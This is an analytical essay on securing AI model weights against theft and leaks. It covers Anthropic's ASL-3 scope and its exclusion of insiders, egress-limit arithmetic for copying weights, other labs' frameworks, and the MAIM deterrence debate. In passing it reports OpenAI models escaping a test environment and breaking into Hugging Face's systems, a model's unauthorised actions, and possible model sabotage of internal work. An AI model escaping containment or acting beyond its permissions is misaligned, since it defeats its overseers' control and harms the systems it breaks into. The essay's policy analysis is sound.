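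Even known incidents took a long time to surface. Google discovered Ding's uploads more than 18 months after they began, and the public learned of the 2023 hack of OpenAI more than a year after its staff did. The Hacktron and Cathedral cases came out sooner because the people responsible wanted to publicise them. Companies also have considerable freedom to keep incidents quiet. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Covering such incidents, KQED noted that no law in force requires developers to tell the public when a model escapes, although California requires companies to disclose breaches of personal data.

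Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* report that both companies' defences are at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter. If they are right, the companies can stop most criminal groups, or nearly can, but not skilled state hackers.

### How far open models trail the frontier

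The value of preventing proliferation also depends on how soon people can legally download an equally capable model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put this delay at about a year in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), which compared test scores and training computing power. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it found an average delay of about three months. The methods differ, so the drop does not precisely measure how much open models have caught up. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, July 2026), a news article, reported a widespread view that open models were three to six months behind, but did not measure the delay.

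Guarding weights against wide spread is most valuable before a model's release and in the first months after it, because the benefit shrinks as open models catch up. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and releases it to customers in April, and an open model matches it in September. A leak in January gives everyone the model's abilities eight months early, a leak in July gives everyone those abilities two months early, and a leak in October makes little difference. Comparisons between released models leave out the period before release, so they understate how far open models trail the best model inside a company.

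An average can also hide differences in the abilities that matter most. An open model may match a closed one at mathematics and programming but know less about pathogens, because its developer removed material about them from the training data. In that case, a leak of the closed model would spread a dangerous ability that people could not otherwise download, even years later.

The delay also depends on choices companies and governments can change. It would be longer if the companies behind the best open models stopped releasing them. Guarding weights does not stop competitors from catching up through distillation.

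A short delay weakens the case for preventing theft by a rival state less than it weakens the case for preventing wide spread. Chinese companies make some of the best open models, so China is at most a few months behind on the abilities those models share. But a state, unlike a small group, could use a stolen model to speed up its AI research and pull ahead in those few months, as in Banerjee's example.

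### Toner's argument about time to adapt

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in the essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that governments cannot keep a dangerous ability scarce for long. Only a few companies can afford to build the first models with a new ability, but better methods and cheaper chips reduce the cost until many others can build one. Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" and thinks society should use it to prepare. For example, defenders could use the best models to find and fix software flaws before AI-assisted hackers exploit them, and governments could guard against engineered diseases by improving the screening of DNA orders and the detection of outbreaks.

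Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that cost $78 million to train, as GPT-4 did by one estimate, would cost roughly $1.2 million four years later and $150,000 after six, even if chips became no cheaper. The eight-month figure comes from past language models and may not apply to every dangerous ability.

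Toner's main objection to lasting nonproliferation follows from this trend. Nuclear weapons always require uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and can be tracked. As the hardware needed for a given AI ability shrinks, a government that wants to keep the ability scarce has to control more and more ordinary computers. Toner thinks this would eventually require intrusive surveillance and would probably still fail.

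The objection is strong against a permanent ban on dangerous models but much weaker against securing weights, because a company can lock down its own servers without monitoring the public. Security also lengthens the adaptation buffer, since a leak on the day a model is finished would leave no time to prepare. Toner's argument therefore supports guarding the newest weights, provided people don't treat the delay as a solution.

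A harder problem is that the buffer may be too short. A software company can fix a flaw in hours, but expanding vaccine production or getting every DNA supplier to screen its orders can take years. If the buffer is only three to six months, adaptation alone will not protect people against an engineered disease. Supporters of nonproliferation can use this to argue for stricter limits, including on the release of open models. Toner can answer that such limits add only a little time, so preparation has to start before the dangerous ability appears. The dispute depends largely on how long the limits would hold and whether governments would use the extra time.

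If open models trail by three to six months, as Perrigo reports, anyone could download a model with hacking skills similar to those used in the Hugging Face break-in between October 2026 and January 2027. Days after the break-in became public, dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyber defence. Toner recommends this kind of preparation, but defences can spread slowly. In the Hacktron case, a year-old fix had not reached OpenAI's forum.

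## Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Guarding the newest weights gives society more time to prepare, but each developer has to decide which thieves it will try to stop. Anthropic sets out its decision in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, first published in September 2023. The policy ties the company's precautions to the abilities of its models. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a package of these precautions that covers both customers who misuse a model and, under the ASL-3 Security Standard, people who try to steal its weights.

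Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that the model needed these protections but could no longer rule it out. The model would need them if it could give people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, a threshold Anthropic called CBRN-3.

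### Who is in scope

The security standard applies to some attackers and leaves out others.

| | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state groups | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams | About ten groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from zero-days |
| States | Programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Programmes that target Anthropic specifically |
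| Insiders | Employees who cannot get access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have this access or can request it, and anyone a state has compromised |

Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is narrower than RAND's SL3. SL3 requires a company to withstand disloyal insiders, while ASL-3 does not cover those with access to the weights.

Anthropic's promise has also become narrower. In 2023, the company promised to harden its security against non-state attackers and to provide some defence against states. In October 2024, it replaced this wording with a list of attackers and put targeted state operations out of scope. The list is more precise, though, and outsiders can use it to judge whether the company keeps its promise.

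### Why Anthropic left out states

Anthropic excluded targeted state attacks because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. This is plausible for the CBRN-3 threshold, because the model might give a graduate the expert knowledge they lack to make a pathogen, but a state with a weapons programme already employs experts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had a separate threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic expected those models to need ASL-4, a stricter standard that it had not yet written.

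However, a state could use a stolen model for much more than weapons design, including hacking. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations for further study but set no threshold for them, and the policy in force in December 2026 still has none. In its reasoning, Anthropic also doesn't count the loss of a technological lead as harm, although this is the main concern of many people who want to keep weights from China. ASL-3 is therefore mostly a standard for preventing proliferation.

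The reasoning fails once a model can greatly speed up AI progress, and Anthropic accepted this in version 2.2 of its policy. For models at that threshold, called AI R&D-5, the policy required at least ASL-4 security, which had to protect against theft by states.

At the threshold below it, AI R&D-4, a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, but the policy required only ASL-3 security. Leaving states out of that standard is hardest to defend at this threshold. In the earlier example, a state's copies of a stolen model handled 200,000 requests at once. If handling each request accomplished even part of a junior researcher's job, the state would gain a larger research staff than any AI company has. Anthropic answered that the dangers it had in mind at this threshold came mainly from a model sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

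Anthropic's models have since moved closer to these thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but said that this threshold was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic was "less confident" than before in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

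### The insider exclusion of May 2025

Until May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded from the threats ASL-3 must protect against were highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect eight days before the company activated ASL-3, excluded all "sophisticated" insiders.

Anthropic's term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because it refers to access, not skill. It means anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. All other insiders are "basic." Among insiders, ASL-3 covers only the basic ones, which leaves out the employees who would find it easiest to steal the weights.

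The version history of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change. The CBRN-3 danger arises when many people can use a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a way of writing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also argued that relatively few employees could steal the weights, so they did not significantly affect the risk.

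The argument about jailbreaks has some merit, since anyone with an account can look for one. But a leak is harder to undo than a jailbreak, because Anthropic cannot recall a leaked file, whereas it aims to strengthen its filters within days or weeks of finding a jailbreak.

The argument about numbers is weaker. Having few potential thieves makes theft less likely but does not limit how many people receive the weights afterwards. One employee who posted them online would create the many unguarded users Anthropic worries about. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks both seem to have started with someone who had permission to hold a copy.

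The change therefore weakened ASL-3's protection against proliferation more than its protection against theft by a rival state, because the standard already did not cover attacks by states that target Anthropic, including those that recruit its employees.

Anthropic still has defences against these insiders, and some of its controls apply to everyone who handles the weights. But the company gave up the obligation to show that its defences are good enough to stop these insiders.

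### More than a hundred controls

Anthropic said in its announcement that the standard includes more than 100 security controls, aimed primarily at sophisticated non-state attackers. They cover the stages of a theft, from taking over an employee's laptop or a supplier's software to moving the weights out of the company's systems.

Two-party authorisation is one of the most important controls. An employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. A hacker who takes over one account cannot reach the weights with it alone, and a disloyal employee has to deceive or recruit a colleague. The control is weaker against an engineer who has a good work reason to request access.

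Anthropic also uses allowed-software lists, so company computers run only programs it has approved. Anthropic says the lists, combined with monitoring software, block less sophisticated malware. They would do little against an attack like SolarWinds, which came through a trusted program.

Changes to the most sensitive code need extra reviews and a digital signature that shows who made them. Anthropic also sets traps for intruders, and its 2024 plans included files of fake model weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open such a file, so anyone who does reveals themselves. This works against outside hackers and employees who don't know which files are fake.

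In its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic expected 5–10% of employees to work on security. In May 2025, the share was 5.2%, including related roles. Anthropic had reported around 8% a year earlier, so either its security staff grew more slowly than the rest of the company or it changed how it counted them.

Anthropic hires outside experts to audit its security and carry out simulated attacks. It did not publish the results in its ASL-3 report, so outsiders know what many of the controls are but not how well they work.

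### How much an egress limit helps

Anthropic considers its most unusual control to be egress limits, which cap how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A thief has to either copy the weights slowly or cause a noticeable surge in traffic. In 2025, Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and did not disclose the rate. It hoped to eventually make them so low that a thief could hardly finish copying the weights before someone noticed.

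Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits), a little more than those of Kimi K3. The last column of the table assumes the thief can compress the file to a quarter of its size.

| Limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time if compressed to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |
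| 5 kilobits per second | 100 years | 25 years |

The last row is roughly RAND's example limit for SL3, 1% of the weights' size per year.

At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy the file overnight. At 10 megabits per second, copying it would take a criminal group almost three weeks, which gives the security team a reasonable chance of catching them. A limit of 1 megabit per second would defeat most thieves who rely on speed, but perhaps not a state. The SolarWinds attackers went undetected for 14 months, long enough to copy the file twice at that rate. Preventing even one full copy in 14 months would require a limit below about 0.44 megabits per second, or 0.11 if the thief can compress the file.

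Loose limits therefore mainly help prevent proliferation, because they slow down less patient attackers. Only very tight limits would seriously obstruct a rival state, and those are harder to combine with serving customers. In the Lambda test mentioned earlier, 16 chips generated 298 tokens a second, or roughly 10 kilobits per second at about four bytes per token. If Anthropic let each group of 16 chips send out only that much, a thief who controlled one group would need 53 years to copy the weights, even after replacing every answer with stolen data. With a thousand groups, the thief could take a different part of the file from each and finish in 19 days.

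The company would therefore have to limit the combined flow from all copies of its model, and raise that limit as it gains customers. A company that uses its model only for its own research can set a much lower limit.

Egress limits also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage drive. And the company has to send weights to new data centres quickly, so it needs at least one fast route that a thief might misuse.

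### Staff at cloud companies

Customers can also use Claude through large cloud companies, which run it in their own data centres. ASL-3 requires Anthropic to document how its models meet the standard there too. These companies must have equivalent controls, including code review by several people, protection against insiders and approval before anyone gets access.

In an online debate, a critic argued that Anthropic was probably not meeting this requirement. The critic estimated that hundreds of people outside Anthropic had the opportunity and motive to steal the weights, or perhaps only tens, depending on whom the partners had authorised. Senior executives at the cloud companies had the strongest motive, since their interests differ from Anthropic's. If Anthropic classed all these people as sophisticated insiders, the standard would not require it to protect the weights against them, and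 few readers of the policy would expect that exclusion.

An Anthropic employee replied that they thought the company was highly protected against every group in scope, including partners' staff who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. They added that the judgement was not theirs to make and that they did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners. They also said that Anthropic would still treat a theft by someone out of scope as a security incident. The two did not reach agreement.

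The reply is clearer about who is covered than about whether the protection works. Outsiders don't know how many people at the partner companies have authorised access, or whether someone with physical access to a server could extract the weights while the model is running. RAND found in 2024 that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet protect against physical tampering, so Anthropic would need strong evidence to show that it can stop a skilled technician at a partner's data centre.

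Better confidential computing would settle much of the dispute, because the owner of a machine could then run the model without being able to read its weights. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a study of using confidential computing throughout research and development among the candidate projects for February 2026. The company selected two other projects, a small-scale test of extreme security practices and a way to verify which weights had produced an output.

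A cloud company would gain nothing from publishing Claude's weights, so the danger of wide spread comes from employees acting on their own. Every partner gives a rival state more people it could recruit and more buildings it could enter.

### What the current policy promises about states

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next threshold. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.4, from July, was still the latest when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December.

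Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons. If a model could help a well-funded team develop new types, Anthropic promises protections that are at least as strong and cover more uses of the model. Neither plan includes a promise to stop states from stealing model weights.

The policy addresses protection against states in its recommendations for the industry. For models that could help develop new weapons or automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. For models that could automate AI research, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that stealing the weights would not make even a team backed by a top-tier state much more dangerous. The same should hold for malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to the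 chief executive. Anthropic excluded these insiders in 2025, and the policy brings them back only as a recommendation.

For models that automate research, Anthropic commits to following the recommendations in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Developers keep their best models and security measures secret, so the conditions may rarely be met.

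Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones determine the pace of development, and the careful one loses its influence. This is a good argument against pausing when several companies have similar models, because a state needs to steal only one of them. It is much weaker if Anthropic has the best model, since a spy agency would then learn more from Anthropic than from any other company. The commitment that applies to a company in the lead partly addresses this, but it requires clear evidence of a lead, and a spy agency may choose its target on much weaker evidence.

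SL4 may also be too low, because a model that could automate AI research would probably be a top-priority target for leading states, and defending against them calls for SL5. In version 2.2, Anthropic expected that it might need more than ASL-4 for such a model.

Anthropic is working on stronger defences and aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027. That is several months after the earliest date at which it thinks its models might automate research. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done less on the accompanying physical security.

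Anthropic can still delay a model voluntarily. In November 2026, it postponed a release by six weeks and limited how its own staff could use the model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the reasons were misuse and unauthorised actions by the model, rather than theft of its weights. However, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's advice to governments, names well-resourced states among the attackers who might want weights.

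### What other developers promise

Elon Musk's company xAI set a security standard similar to Anthropic's. In its August 2025 risk management framework, it described its security as sufficient to keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels directly. It recommended SL2 for models that could give significant help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI development, and SL4 for models that can fully automate it. Google thus recommended the most security for the models a rival state would gain the most from, and the least for those where the danger comes from many small groups, even though SL2 is not designed to stop organised crime or disloyal insiders. Like Anthropic, it addressed its recommendations to the whole field,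 because one company's security achieves less if others don't do the same.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 bases its requirements on a model's abilities. A model with "High" capability needs measures such as layered defences, restricted access and audits. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. This promise is stronger than anything Anthropic now commits to unconditionally. But OpenAI did not name the attackers, so outsiders cannot tell whether it means to stop a foreign intelligence service or only criminals.

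Meta's February 2025 framework covered release as well as theft because the company was then publishing the weights of its main models. Meta committed to keeping a high-risk model within a core research team. It would stop developing a critical-risk model and protect it from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. For a company that publishes weights, withholding a model does more to prevent proliferation than any control on its servers.

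## The Superintelligence Strategy proposal to guard against terrorists, not superpowers

Anthropic's security standard does not cover attacks by states that target the company. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, defends a similar limit as good policy for AI companies in general. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI company Scale AI at the time. They want companies to stop well-resourced terrorists and employees who would leak weights out of conviction, but not necessarily the strongest states.

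*On the rationality of deterring ASI* (Hendrycks, 2025), a forum post announcing the paper, sets the target at RAND's SL3 or SL4. This is stricter than Anthropic's standard, since both levels require protection against insiders with access to the weights, and SL4 should also stop most routine attacks by leading states. If OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, as the *Financial Times* reported, even this more modest target may require them to improve.

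### Why terrorists come first

If a government attacks other countries with a stolen model, they can strike back at its economy and armed forces. A terrorist group has little to strike and may not fear retaliation, so Hendrycks thinks that deterrence cannot reliably restrain it and that countries have to keep the weights out of its hands.

The superpowers also share an interest in keeping model weights from terrorists. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview, Hendrycks calls chemical and biological weapons "poor man's atom bombs". They appeal most to groups without nuclear weapons and add little to the power of a state that already has nuclear weapons. China and the United States would therefore both lose if a model with expert-level virology skills spread widely. This argument is plausible for biology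 but not for abilities such as hacking or AI research, which a superpower would want for itself.

Security that could stop a superpower, by contrast, would take many years to build. Hendrycks told Frazier that China could follow nearly everything at xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by exploiting one zero-day vulnerability in the messaging program Slack, and that it could also break into the iPhones of a few decision-makers. An AI company cannot fix these weaknesses alone, because other companies make the software.

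A company that guards against a superpower could also lose much of its workforce. Hendrycks estimates that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the top researchers at these companies. He says the Chinese government could pressure them through relatives in China or when they visit, though he does not accuse them of spying. A company determined to keep China out might dismiss them, or demand security clearances that many of its staff could not get. Hendrycks thinks it would then fall behind its competitors.

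*Superintelligence Strategy* also treats the public release of dangerous weights as possibly a greater threat than theft by a superpower, because a release gives the weights to every terrorist group at once. This supports the paper's ranking of terrorists above superpowers, but it also limits what its security target can achieve. If open models trail closed ones by three to six months, a patient group can wait and download an open model comparable to the one it could not steal. Guarding closed models against terrorists therefore does much more good if developers also withhold the most dangerous open ones.

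"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes two other barriers against terrorists. Governments would track advanced chips, and companies would detect and refuse dangerous requests. Neither would do much to stop terrorists from using stolen weights, because the small group in the earlier example needed only 96 chips, which it could rent, and a thief who runs a private copy escapes the company's monitoring.

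### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The last reason Superintelligence Strategy gives is that trying to shut a superpower out completely could provoke it to attack. This reason depends on the paper's predictions about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than the best human experts at almost every intellectual task.

A project to build superintelligence threatens other countries in two ways. Its developers might lose control of the superintelligence, which would endanger everyone. If they kept control, their government might use it to dominate rivals, for example by inventing a missile defence that makes their nuclear weapons useless. Rivals that expect either outcome have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds.

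*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. But the threat in MAIM is to stop a project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

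Their main example of a project worth disrupting is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. Hendrycks imagines a company that goes from about 200 human researchers to 100,000 AI researchers, each working 100 times as fast as a person, for a nominal workforce of ten million. Experiments take time and computing power, so discoveries would speed up by less than the 50,000-fold increase in labor, but the company could still leave its rivals far behind. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the process to take months or years, which would give other states time to respond.

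The response would escalate in steps. A state might begin by spying and move on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks, disable the power station that supplies a data centre, or fire missiles at the building. The last step would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that countries build data centres far from cities, so that an attack on the power supply doesn't also cut off homes and hospitals.

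Stealing a project's weights could serve some of the same purpose as sabotaging it. The company keeps its own copy and can continue working, but it may lose the lead that the rival fears. For this reason, a commenter defending *Superintelligence Strategy* in response to Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* said theft was arguably a type of maiming attack.

### How espionage could prevent a war

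Suppose an American company builds a huge data centre to serve its customers. Chinese spies who can read the company's messages will learn what the building is for. Without those messages, China would see only satellite pictures of a large, heavily guarded site, and might assume that a recursion is about to begin and attack it. In this case, the company's poor security prevents an unnecessary attack.

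Hendrycks compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly over their territory to observe military activity. They gave up some secrecy because each felt safer knowing what the others were doing.

Access to a rival's project also makes the threat of sabotage believable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar standoff and argues that it is stable only if each side can see into the other's projects and disrupt them. States could increase both abilities on purpose. If so, a company could make the world more dangerous by becoming too hard to spy on.

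The possibility of theft may also discourage war. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They advise countries not to protect AI development in ways that look like a drastic escalation.

However, most of this argument does not depend on a rival being able to steal weights. A rival can learn what a company's project is doing from its messages and staff, and can stop it by cutting the power, even if the company has locked up its weights. The ability to steal weights matters only to a country that hopes to catch up by theft.

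That hope is also the riskiest one to encourage, because a state that steals a model capable of automating AI research could start its own recursion, which MAIM is meant to prevent. The theft would also give terrorists a second place to steal the weights from. Spies who can monitor a rival's progress can often steal its secrets too. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that there is a fine line between spying to monitor a rival's progress and stealing secrets to get there first.

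### When the ranking flips

Whether companies should spend more on preventing a terrorist attack with a stolen model than on preventing theft by a superpower depends on how likely each is and how much security reduces the risk, as well as on which would be worse. The figures in this example are invented and express all harm, including deaths, in dollars.

| | Terrorists misuse stolen weights | A rival state steals weights |
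|---|---|---|
| Harm if it happens | $5 trillion | $2 trillion |
| Chance without extra security | 2% | 30% |
| Chance with extra security | 0.5% | 20% |
| Expected harm without extra security | $100 billion | $600 billion |
| Expected harm prevented | $75 billion | $200 billion |
| Cost of the extra security | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| Harm prevented per dollar spent | $75 | $10 |

The terrorist attack is worse if it happens, but theft by the state causes six times as much expected harm because it is much more likely. The first dollar should still go towards stopping terrorists, since it prevents more than seven times as much harm as a first dollar spent on stopping the state. Hendrycks could therefore be right about priorities even if a rival state were the larger danger overall.

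The order reverses if security against terrorists achieves less. Suppose that most groups could download an open model a few months later, so that guarding the closed model reduced the chance of an attack by only 0.1 percentage points. Each dollar spent on stopping terrorists would then prevent $5 of harm, half as much as a dollar spent on stopping the state. In the example, the order also reverses if the cost of superpower-proof security falls from $20 billion to below about $2.7 billion.

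The harm from terrorism is also disputable. One commenter on *On the rationality of deterring ASI* points out that the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which *Superintelligence Strategy* cites, killed 13 people after a great deal of work by the group responsible. The commenter argues that nerve gas would remain less effective than bombs or knives even with better advice from an AI. This doubt is reasonable for chemical weapons but weaker for engineered diseases, which can spread far beyond the people first attacked. In the example, stopping terrorists remains the better use of a dollar as long as the harm is above about $670 billion.

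These comparisons only determine which kind of security to pay for first. Stopping the state still prevents $10 of harm for every dollar spent, so a government that can afford both kinds should buy both. The case against doing so in "Superintelligence Strategy" depends on the paper's claim that stronger security could provoke an attack.

In the example, superpower-proof security has a net benefit of $180 billion. If a war over AI would cost $20 trillion, an increase of 0.9 percentage points in the chance of war would cancel that benefit. If the security instead made war less likely, its net benefit would be larger than the table shows. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how the security would affect the chance of war, and people who disagree about MAIM often disagree about whether it would make war more or less likely.

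### Would deterrence hold?

Tolerating espionage makes more sense if both sides do it, but Arnold doubts that they would be equally exposed. American companies have lax security, while leading Chinese companies work closely with a government that can watch its own citizens with few restrictions. If China can see into American projects but the United States cannot see into Chinese ones, American openness reassures only China.

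Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and American analysts can study them. But these are finished models that the companies chose to release, so they reveal little about a secret project that is still under way.

Arnold also thinks chips and data centres, the easiest things to watch from outside, are poor guides to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with its R1 model in January 2025, partly because it had relied on better algorithms instead of more hardware. Spotting such an advance early requires access to researchers' discussions or code. This supports the argument for tolerating some espionage, but the most useful spying would also reveal the know-how a rival needs to catch up.

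*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could eventually rely less on spies, because the threat of sabotage would give them the leverage to demand inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this is circular. A state can threaten to respond to a dangerous project only if it can recognise one, and it may need the inspections to do that. Until inspectors are in place, MAIM depends on spies, who can succeed only if security is imperfect.

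MIRI also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Engineers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to one from before the damage. The Stuxnet worm, which destroyed uranium centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about AI that the essay's author had seen, players' repeated sabotage slowed each other's projects but never stopped them. If MIRI is right, a country that leaves its companies exposed gets less protection from MAIM than Hendrycks hopes, while its rival can still steal the weights.

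Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can be useful even if it isn't certain to stop a project. A state determined to continue would have to spend money and time protecting its data centres, which would slow its research and reveal its intentions. But Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

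Wildeford and Delaney question whether the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others. They think China could very likely steal an American model, and could use it to keep up. Weak security would then give China less reason to attack, because it would not have to fear a lasting American lead. The same reasoning suggests that very strong security could make MAIM more necessary by making a large lead possible.

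Wildeford and Delaney also describe an alternative in which the United States conceals its progress, protects its AI projects and threatens massive retaliation against anyone who attacks them. This would require security strong enough to keep out a superpower, because China could learn the state of an American project by stealing its latest model. They call the approach risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreement on what would trigger an attack. It would also keep open the possibility of an American victory, which Hendrycks expects China to fight to prevent.

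Two of the three RAND researchers have since written about other ways to keep the peace. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive attack. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the systems AI depends on more resilient, and draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

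Protection can make a standoff safer. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles, for example, are so hard to find that a country can still hit back after a surprise attack, so it has less need to strike first in a crisis. A well-protected AI project could similarly give its owner less reason to panic. The comparison fails if the rival sees the project as a bid for dominance, because protecting it would then leave the rival less time to act.

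MAIM may not last long in any case. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a deterrence regime is likely to be temporary because improving hardware and algorithms would make smaller projects viable, and these would be easier to hide and harder to destroy. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until countries can move to a more verifiable system. If security that can stop a superpower takes years to build, a company that waits until deterrence breaks down will start too late.

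It may also be hard to keep security strong enough to stop terrorists but too weak to stop superpowers. Another commenter on Hendrycks's post argues that AI will make it easier to rewrite software and prove mathematically that it is free of certain flaws. Ordinary defenses against criminals would then gradually come to stop states too. AI also helps attackers, as the Hacktron break-in showed, so small groups may gain skills that only states used to have. A company would then need to approach SL5 just to keep terrorists out.

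### Brundage's case for protecting the weights

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disagrees with people he jokingly calls "security doomers". They think that companies cannot protect AI systems from leading states, or could do so only by slowing research too much. Brundage accepts most of their evidence, including that Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the American government, and that Israel and the United States sabotaged a nuclear site that Iran had taken great care to protect.

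Brundage also agrees that companies cannot keep most of their ideas secret, because researchers can pass them on in a sentence or two and often change jobs. Trying to stop this would mean restricting the conversations that research depends on.

Like RAND, Brundage thinks weights are easier to guard, even against states, because the files are large and few people need direct access to them. Almost everyone who uses a model, including most researchers at the company that made it, only needs to send it requests or train it further through a restricted interface. Companies could therefore make weights very hard to steal while still letting people use the models.

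Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, already do something similar. They hold secret keys that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, and they routinely keep them safe while billions of people depend on them. But a key is tiny and can stay inside one specialised device, whereas a popular model runs on thousands of chips in many buildings. The example shows that a secret can be widely used and still strictly protected, but not that companies can do this for AI at a reasonable cost.

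For the most sensitive models, Brundage proposes measures much like those in RAND's higher levels, including hardware at both ends of every cable to let through only approved kinds of data, up to a daily limit. Less sensitive models would have looser rules. He wants governments and companies to share much of the cost. Governments could fund research on confidential computing and help chipmakers deploy it sooner, and companies could share designs for secure interfaces.

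This answers a large part of Hendrycks's argument about the workforce. If researchers cannot copy the weights, a company does not need to dismiss everyone whom a foreign government might threaten. It can instead vet the few people who maintain the protected systems much more strictly. The restrictions would still make some research harder, especially studies of a model's inner workings.

Brundage's proposal also fits MAIM better than it first appears, because a rival could still read messages, learn about new methods and attack power supplies to try to stop a project. The rival would lose only the option of stealing the finished model. Hendrycks and Khoja might see that as a loss, because a country that can't steal its rivals' models may be more tempted to attack, but people who fear a recursion in two countries at once would see it as an advantage.

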